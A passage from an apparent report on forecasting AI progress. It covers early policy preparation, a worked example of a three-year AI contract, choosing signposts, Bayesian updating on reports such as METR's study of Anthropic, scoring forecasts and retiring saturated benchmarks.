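Security policy therefore requires access to models before release, which a government has to negotiate in advance. A laboratory demonstration doesn't settle whether an attack would work in practice, because real attackers face obstacles that a test may leave out. Sarma and colleagues would still plan for the earlier plausible dates here, since starting a testing team too soon does much less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous ability.

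The advice on research is less complete. It gives governments a reason not to cut a programme whenever forecasts change, but no way to decide how large the programme should be. It also rests partly on the goal of keeping the United States ahead of its competitors, which won't persuade a smaller country that mainly buys AI from abroad.

Jobs policy can respond to actual changes in employment only if the necessary systems already exist. Unemployment insurance needs money in reserve, retraining needs places and teachers, and benefits that move with a worker between jobs need new laws. These take years to arrange. In the British scenarios Transformation Economy and Take-Off, large and sudden job losses begin in 2029. If a new system takes three years to build, a government that starts when it sees those losses will not finish until 2032. It could instead pass the laws and build the payment system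 in 2027, then start payments only when unemployment rises.

### What over-preparing costs

The argument for preparing early assumes that over-preparing is cheap, because a government can still use its experts and testing facilities on ordinary AI.

The case against preparing is that many preparations do harm beyond the money they use up. Rules written too soon can favour large companies that can afford lawyers over start-ups that can't. Restrictions on open models can concentrate power in a few companies and stop defenders from using tools that would protect them. Sarma and colleagues observe that such harms are spread thinly and appear late, while a disaster that officials failed to prepare for is vivid and easy to blame on them. Officials may therefore over-prepare to protect themselves.

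Both sides can be right about different measures. In a hypothetical variation on the earlier ministry example, each measure costs £10 million and saves £100 million if AI progress accelerates. The measures differ only in what happens if it doesn't.

| Measure | If acceleration doesn't happen | Chance of acceleration needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing team | Does other work worth £8 million | 2% |
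| Contingency plan | Has no other use | 10% |
| Premature rule | Costs businesses another £40 million | 36% |

At both the running example's 30% and the superforecasters' 13% for rapid progress, the ministry should pay for the team and the plan but hold back the rule. It could also draft the rule now and pass it only if the evidence becomes stronger, which avoids most of the cost to businesses. The argument for preparing early is therefore strong for skills, testing and plans, but much weaker for restrictions that are hard to remove.

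### A three-year AI contract

A company can apply the same reasoning to its own purchases. Suppose the accounting firm that was deciding how many trainees to hire also wants an AI system for routine audit work from 2027 to 2029. It has three offers:

- A fixed contract costs £1 million a year for three years, with no right to leave.
- An annual contract costs £1.2 million in 2027 and whatever the market price is after that.
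- A contract with a break clause costs £1.1 million a year, and the firm can leave after the first or second year for a fee of £200,000.

The table shows each contract's total cost in millions of pounds. The figures are illustrative, and the weights come from the running example. Prices rise in a stall because investors have stopped covering the suppliers' losses.

| Trajectory | Market price in 2027, 2028, 2029 | Fixed | Annual | Break clause |
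|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall (7%) | 1.2, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Slower progress (21%) | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Continued progress (42%) | 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Acceleration (30%) | 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Expected cost | | 3.00 | 2.32 | 2.35 |
| Maximum regret | | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

With the break clause, the firm stays for three years if progress stalls and leaves after the first year otherwise. If progress continues, for example, it pays £1.1 million for the first year, the £200,000 fee to leave, and market prices of £0.6 million and £0.3 million for the next two years, a total of £2.2 million.

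A different contract is best on each of the three tests. The fixed contract has the lowest worst-case cost, the annual contract has the lowest expected cost, and the break clause has by far the smallest maximum regret. The break clause costs only £30,000 more on average than the annual contract, and saves £900,000 if prices rise. If the other trajectories keep their proportions, the break clause has a lower expected cost than the annual contract once the chance of a stall passes 10%. The fixed contract has a lower expected cost than the break clause only when that chance passes about 71%.

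However, prices could also rise without a stall if, as in Augmented Growth, so many people want to use AI that computing power runs short. If a shortage raised prices by the same amount in one in ten of the cases where progress continues, the total chance of a rise would be about 11%, and the break clause would also have the lowest expected cost. The firm should choose the clause unless £30,000 matters more to it than the risk of paying £4.2 million.

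The four trajectories describe only AI capability, so the firm also has to test the contracts against other shocks. If regulators forbid it to rely on AI from 2028, the fixed contract still costs £3 million, compared with £1.2 million for the annual contract and £1.3 million with the break clause. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the firm loses its low fixed price and may lose any money it has paid in advance. It should therefore pay monthly or yearly, even if that means giving up a discount, and make sure it can move its records to another supplier in a usable form.

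With a fixed contract for a 2026 model, the firm might by 2029 be overpaying for audits that are slower and less accurate than its competitors'. The contract should let the firm move to newer models, and should specify results, such as the share of errors the system finds, rather than a particular model. It should also require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model, because a new version that is better on average may still be worse at some of the firm's work.

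A break clause is valuable only if the firm notices when to use it. If progress continued and the firm stayed for all three years, it would pay £3.3 million, more than under the fixed contract. The firm could avoid this by keeping a few hundred finished audits with known errors and running every serious competing model on them two months before each break date. It would need clients' permission to use their records this way, which is easier to get when they sign up than two years later.

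## Revising the forecast as evidence arrives

A forecast needs regular checks. The forecaster lists signposts, which are observations that would raise or lower the probability of a scenario, and writes down beforehand what each result would mean. They then review the forecast on fixed dates and after major events, record every change and the reason for it, and score each question once they know the outcome.

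Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews would be too slow if very capable systems arrive in the late 2020s. A quarterly review is enough for most people, with an extra one after any result they had said in advance would move a probability by more than about five points. Fixed review dates are easy to miss, though. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter, but the AI Futures Project didn't publish its second-quarter update until August because it had been busy with *AI 2040* and other work.

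### Choosing signposts

Sarma and colleagues recommend watching five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic use, investment in computing power, and abilities that matter for national security. The table adds one observation for each area and the chance of seeing it by December 2027 under each trajectory. The observations and percentages are illustrative.

| Area | Observation by December 2027 | Stall | Slower | Continued | Acceleration |
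|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A model passes 80% on a new reasoning test within three months of the test's release | 5% | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| AI research | Outside assessors find two leading companies improving models at twice their pace before October 2025 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| Economic use | Half of firms in McKinsey's survey report an effect on earnings | 25% | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| Computing power | Nobody has trained a model with more compute than the largest of 2026 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
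| Security | A government tester reports that an AI system completed a weeks-long simulated attack unaided | 5% | 25% | 60% | 90% |

A signpost helps tell the scenarios apart only if the percentages in its row differ. The earnings signpost barely separates continued progress from acceleration, though an employer might still track it to learn about adoption. The AI research signpost measures the pace of improvement rather than the share of research that AI does. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more automation just to maintain the current rate of progress, so that share is also likely to rise under continued progress.

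To revise all four weights, the forecaster multiplies each by its percentage in the row and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose nobody has trained a larger model by December 2027. The weight on a stall rises from 7% to about 25%, and the weight on slower progress rises from 21% to about 32%. Continued progress falls from 42% to about 25%, and acceleration falls from 30% to about 18%. A forecaster who tracked only the probability of acceleration would miss that the chance of a stall had more than tripled.

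Signposts also help in checking other people's forecasts. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without giving any intermediate predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplies a testable definition, sets out what would have to happen beforehand, and gives the prediction a 6% chance of coming true. Readers could then check long before the deadline whether events were matching the prediction.

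### A published forecast with regular reviews

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook covering 36 months, combines probabilities, signposts and planned responses. AI tools search for relevant news and draft assessments, which the institute's experts review. In the version of 6 August 2026, the institute assigned a 5% probability to a plateau, 50% to continued pace and 45% to accelerated pace.

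The institute's 45% for acceleration doesn't conflict with the running example's 30%, because the institute defines acceleration more loosely. Under its definition, AI contributes meaningfully to AI research, which Anthropic and OpenAI already report, and very capable systems are plausible but not required. However, the institute has no category for a moderate slowdown. It gives 5% to a plateau, while the running example gives 28% to a stall and slower progress combined. A data-centre investor who could survive continued progress but not a slowdown would learn little from the outlook.

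Its best feature is that it links probabilities to actions. The institute lists 33 measures and considers 20 of them worth taking in any of its three futures. Another eight are worth taking only if progress doesn't plateau, and five, such as emergency tax plans, only if it accelerates. A government that follows the list can therefore ignore most changes in the probability of acceleration, except when it reviews those five.

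### Why a threshold should start a review

Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires", which attach an automatic response to each signpost. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached the ceiling of tests meant to last for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people argue about its importance when a system reaches it, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

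A threshold in Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, illustrates the problem. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly attributable to AI. Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely by the time a model reached the threshold.

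In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. By early November, it was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, concluded from the results that the company had already met it. But METR's range for the speed-up extended well below a doubling, so people could still disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold, even though it was defined by a number.

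The warning applies more to how an organisation responds to evidence than to how it interprets it. A forecaster who writes down in January that a certain result would double the odds of acceleration will find it harder to explain the result away in June. Sarma and colleagues themselves suggest reconsidering longer timelines if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. An organisation can name the person who will call that review and prepare a draft response, but wait until the review to decide whether to use it.

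### Two reports and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the running example, acceleration has a 30% probability, or odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. That figure already reflects OpenAI's report on itself and METR's study of Anthropic, so updating on them again would count them twice.

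Suppose instead that outside assessors publish a study in March 2027 finding that another company's research has sped up sharply. The forecaster thinks the chance of such a finding is 60% if the world is heading for acceleration and 30% otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds therefore double to 0.86, and the probability rises to 46%. This is above the 44% at which the office worker's two-year bet becomes a better choice than broad expertise.

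Two weeks later, a different company publishes richer data showing only a small gain. The forecaster gives this report a ratio of 0.7. The odds fall to 0.6 and the probability to 37.5%, so broad expertise is the better choice again. If neither report helps distinguish among the other three trajectories, continued progress now also has a probability of 37.5%.

All the ratios are illustrative, and the first crossing depends on one that nobody could judge exactly. If that ratio had been 1.8 instead of 2, the first report would have raised the probability to 43.5%, just short of the crossover. Someone who read both reports on the same day would have multiplied the odds by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, moved from 30% to 37.5%, and never preferred the bet.

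### Shared sources and hidden evidence

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. In November 2026, readers could easily have counted the same evidence more than once. METR published its report on the 5th, and Cotra published her essay the next day. On the 10th, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and named METR's report as the most important reason. Cotra's essay also discusses the report, and she thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments on the essay.

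Treating the three as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, would multiply the odds by eight and raise a 30% probability to 77%. The essay and the forecast contained new analysis that might justify small further revisions, but nearly all the new data came from METR. It helps to trace every claim in the log to the people who made the measurement and count each measurement once.

Forecasters should give less weight to a report that relies on hidden data, but they should not ignore it. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR admitted readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. METR added that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so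 readers can at least see which conclusions they are taking on trust.

A finding is weaker evidence when readers can't check the data behind it. Suppose a finding with fully public data would have a 60% chance of being reported under acceleration and a 20% chance otherwise, a ratio of 3. Now suppose the data are hidden and there is a one-in-four chance that the assessors misread them, in which case they would be 60% likely to report the finding whatever the truth. The chance of a report is still 60% under acceleration, but otherwise rises to 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. The ratio therefore drops from 3 to 2, the figure used for the March report.

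### Acting on the first report

At 46%, the two-year bet's expected score is only 0.12 points higher than that of broad expertise. If the office worker resigned that week, she would give up a job she might not get back in exchange for that small expected gain.

Suppose she knows that the second report is two weeks away. She thinks a modest result has a 56% chance under acceleration and an 80% chance otherwise, which gives the ratio of 0.7. If she starts from a 46% chance of acceleration, the chance of a modest result is 69%, and after such a result the bet would be 0.5 points worse than broad expertise. Waiting for the report therefore gains her 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.34 points on average, which is probably more than she would lose from a two-week delay.

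There was a similar reason to wait in November 2026. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. Anyone who could delay a decision until then didn't have to rely on METR's study alone.

For choices that are hard to reverse, it makes sense to require a margin between the probability that starts a bet and the one that ends it. The office worker could start the bet only if the probability of acceleration passes 50% and stays there at the next review, and leave it only if the probability falls below 40%. This would stop her from changing jobs every time a new report moved her forecast a few points. She needs no margin for small, reversible steps, such as spending a day a week on the business idea.

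### Revisions should average zero

A forecaster who expects the next report to raise a probability should raise it now. If the forecast is 30% before the March report, the possible forecasts after it, weighted by their chances, must average 30%. If there is a 40% chance of moving to 46%, the forecast must otherwise fall to about 19%, because 0.4 × 46% + 0.6 × 19% is about 30%. A forecaster who plans to move up after a striking report but stay at 30% after a dull one is being inconsistent.

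In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that many forecasters made a related mistake by revising their forecasts too late. He thinks they should have made much of the revision months before METR reported what it found inside Anthropic, based on what the company's staff were already saying. But the finding surprised several of them. He reports that Kokotajlo had given acceleration of this kind about a 4% chance, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

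An unlikely result can justify a large revision if it occurs but only a small one if it doesn't. If a result with a 4% chance of occurring would raise a forecast from 25% to 60%, its absence should lower the forecast only to about 23.5%. A sudden jump therefore doesn't prove that the forecasters updated badly. If they made a mistake, it was in giving the result only a 4% chance beforehand.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test for forecasts that move too much. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest when the probability p is 50% and zero when the answer is known. If people update correctly, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

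The March report satisfies the test. A 40% chance of rising by 16 points and a 60% chance of falling by 11 give an average movement of 0.017. Uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.21 to 0.193. It reaches zero when the question is settled, so forecasts that start at 30% should have a total movement of 0.21 on average. If a forecaster goes from 30% to 60% and back twice, then drops to zero when acceleration doesn't happen, the total is 0.45.

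One such path could be bad luck. But if a forecaster's movement across dozens of settled questions exceeds the fall in uncertainty, they are probably overreacting to news. Too little movement suggests they are ignoring it.

In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts, while the less skilled tended to repeat their first answers or make rare, large changes. Those who moved in small steps were more accurate because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct, so shrinking every revision wouldn't necessarily improve a forecast.

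### Scoring settled questions

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Redwood Research's 6% forecast for powerful AI by early 2027 will score 0.06² = 0.0036 if powerful AI does not arrive by then and 0.94² ≈ 0.88 if it does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

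Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance expects to score 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying it won't happen. One result is weak evidence of skill, so the scores are worth averaging over many questions, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same few models. The log should keep every dated version of a forecast, because a person who reaches the right answer the day before the deadline deserves less credit than one who held it for a year.

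A forecaster can learn more from the direction of the errors than from the average score. Todd made five formal forecasts about AI. Three outcomes fell within his ranges, and the other two were much higher than he expected. Five forecasts are too few to judge his ranges, but two misses in the same direction were a good reason to look for a common cause.

A useful log entry records the expected and actual numbers side by side. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* contains a good example. Its author had expected AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thinks it is around 20 times as long. A year later, a reader can still tell from those numbers which belief changed and by how much, which they couldn't from an entry like "Coding progress surprised me."

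### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its AI forecasts more publicly than most groups, though it has also changed its milestones. Besides the automated coder, it forecasts a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Kokotajlo's forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
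| By April 2025 | AGI in 2028, previously 2027 | New models, including Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 |
| Late 2025 | AGI in about 2030 | Less expected help from AI in research |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly faster progress and a broader model |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

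According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the group published its scenario. That spring, he said that if METR's time horizons were growing faster, it would be clear by the summer and he would move his dates earlier. This is a good signpost because he named in advance the evidence and the direction in which he would revise his forecast.

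Instead, his dates moved later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Other careful forecasters had also moved their dates later. In August, ryan_greenblatt lowered his chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought plausible. He also gave the best argument against the change, that METR's steady trend made automation by 2033 more likely.

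Critics overreacted to the revision. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was". But a median of 2030 still leaves a substantial chance of AGI before that term ends in January 2029. Marcus also reported that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was angry at having been misled. If readers treat every revision as an admission of error, forecasters have a reason to avoid revising. Publishing probabilities for fixed dates helps, because readers can then see that a later median may mean only that the chance of AGI by an early date has fallen from, say, 35% to 25%.

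The evidence supports the direction of the April 2026 revision, but Kokotajlo and colleagues may have counted some of it twice. They adopted METR's new task set, added new models and shortened their doubling time, and these three changes rest largely on the same measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, although that model's measured horizon was already in the forecast. At a steady doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total change.

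The group delayed its forecast in 2025 because it expected less help from AI in research. METR then found much more of it, and the group revised its dates again in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 times put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic had pointed out that, by the group's own earlier estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point. Either research had sped up very abruptly or at least one of the estimates was poor, so the group had good reason to check the measurement as well as revise its dates.

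Whether METR's report justifies the size of the change depends on where each person started. Suppose Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. Moving to just over 50% would require a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which is reasonable for METR's report. Lifland's median had been about 2030, so he might have started at 20%, in which case he would have needed a ratio of 4. That is a lot to get from a study of one company with most of its best evidence removed, although the group also cited other sources.

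Lifland and colleagues, who published five days after METR, warned that their modelling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. Eight days later, OpenAI reported much less acceleration. If that report had a likelihood ratio of 0.7, a forecaster who had put the chance of 2027 at 55% would lower it to 46%, and 2027 would no longer be more likely than not. thezvi had already put the chance slightly below 50%. The evidence justifies moving the dates earlier, but not treating 2027 as the default for planning.

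Returning to 2027 also doesn't show that the original forecast was right. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo should get credit for the probability he gave it in early 2025, lose some for the one he gave in December, and be scored the same way on the other forecasts in the log. Sarma and colleagues call the difference between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence" for decision-makers. That may be true for a ministry building expertise it will need anyway, but the difference can determine whether a two-year business plan succeeds.

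### Replacing worn-out measures

A benchmark stops being useful for revising a forecast when the best models score close to its maximum. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with around 90% for experts. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. A forecaster watching only that score would see a plateau and might wrongly raise the probability of a stall in AI progress.

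Even a list of signposts goes out of date. Sarma and colleagues' table of indicators, written in early 2026, shows models scoring well below experts on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Another chapter of the same review reports a score of about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 for one Google model, and by September the best FrontierMath score was 94%. Each signpost therefore needs a date beside its current value and a rule for when to retire it, such as when the best score passes 90% or a time horizon exceeds the longest task tested.

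The forecaster should choose a replacement before the old measure fails and run both on the same models for a while. If a model has a horizon of ten hours on the old tasks and six on the new ones, the forecaster should log the drop as a result of the new tasks and leave every probability unchanged. The past trend also needs refitting on the new tasks, as it did after METR's January revision. Reaching the old measure's ceiling sooner than expected is evidence of fast progress, but the forecaster should count it only once.

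Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, tests that software generates on the spot, and questions that developers never see. These make it harder for a model to do well by remembering answers, but tests with automatic scoring still favour tidy tasks, as Naam points out. He prefers records of real work and cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. But companies choose what to release, so such records need outside checks.

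thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI has asked other companies to publish how well their base models predict text, as a shared measure of pace. This would be useful for comparing companies, but it would say nothing about which jobs a system could do. Two or three imperfect measures with different weaknesses are safer than one. For the office worker, a record of how often agents finish contract work without correction would be more useful than any of the mathematics scores.

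### When to rebuild the scenarios

Bayes' rule compares only the scenarios on the list. If a result is very unlikely under all of them, the calculation still raises the probability of whichever one fits best. A forecaster can guard against this by reserving some probability, perhaps 5%, for unlisted futures. Suppose something happens that had a 2% chance under every listed scenario but a 25% chance if the future was an unlisted one. The reserve then rises from 5% to about 40%, a strong sign that the list needs a new scenario.

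A deliberate pause in AI development would probably require a new trajectory. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown of that kind in their forecast, and the four existing trajectories are defined only by what AI can do at the end of 2029. A pause could make 2029 look like slower progress while companies kept their chips and research ideas. Capability might then jump soon after the pause ended, leaving anyone who had planned for years of gradual change unprepared. If progress slowed because investors stopped paying for data centres, reweighting the existing trajectories would be enough, since slower progress and a stall already cover that case.

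Very uneven progress is another reason to rebuild the forecast. In November 2026, AI was helping to prove famous theorems, while METR's staff judged none of the AI's designs for new evaluations useful. If that gap widened, the "continued progress" trajectory would cover two different job markets, one for work that software can check and another for work that depends on judgement. The office worker would need to split the trajectory in two because she would choose different skills for each market, but a ministry planning its cyber defences might not need to.

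A forecaster who rebuilds a set of scenarios should keep the old ones and their probabilities in the log until their deadline, even after no longer using them to make decisions, so that rebuilding isn't a way to escape a bad score. The new set needs its own starting date and probabilities. The evidence that prompted it shouldn't count again as support for a scenario written to explain that evidence.
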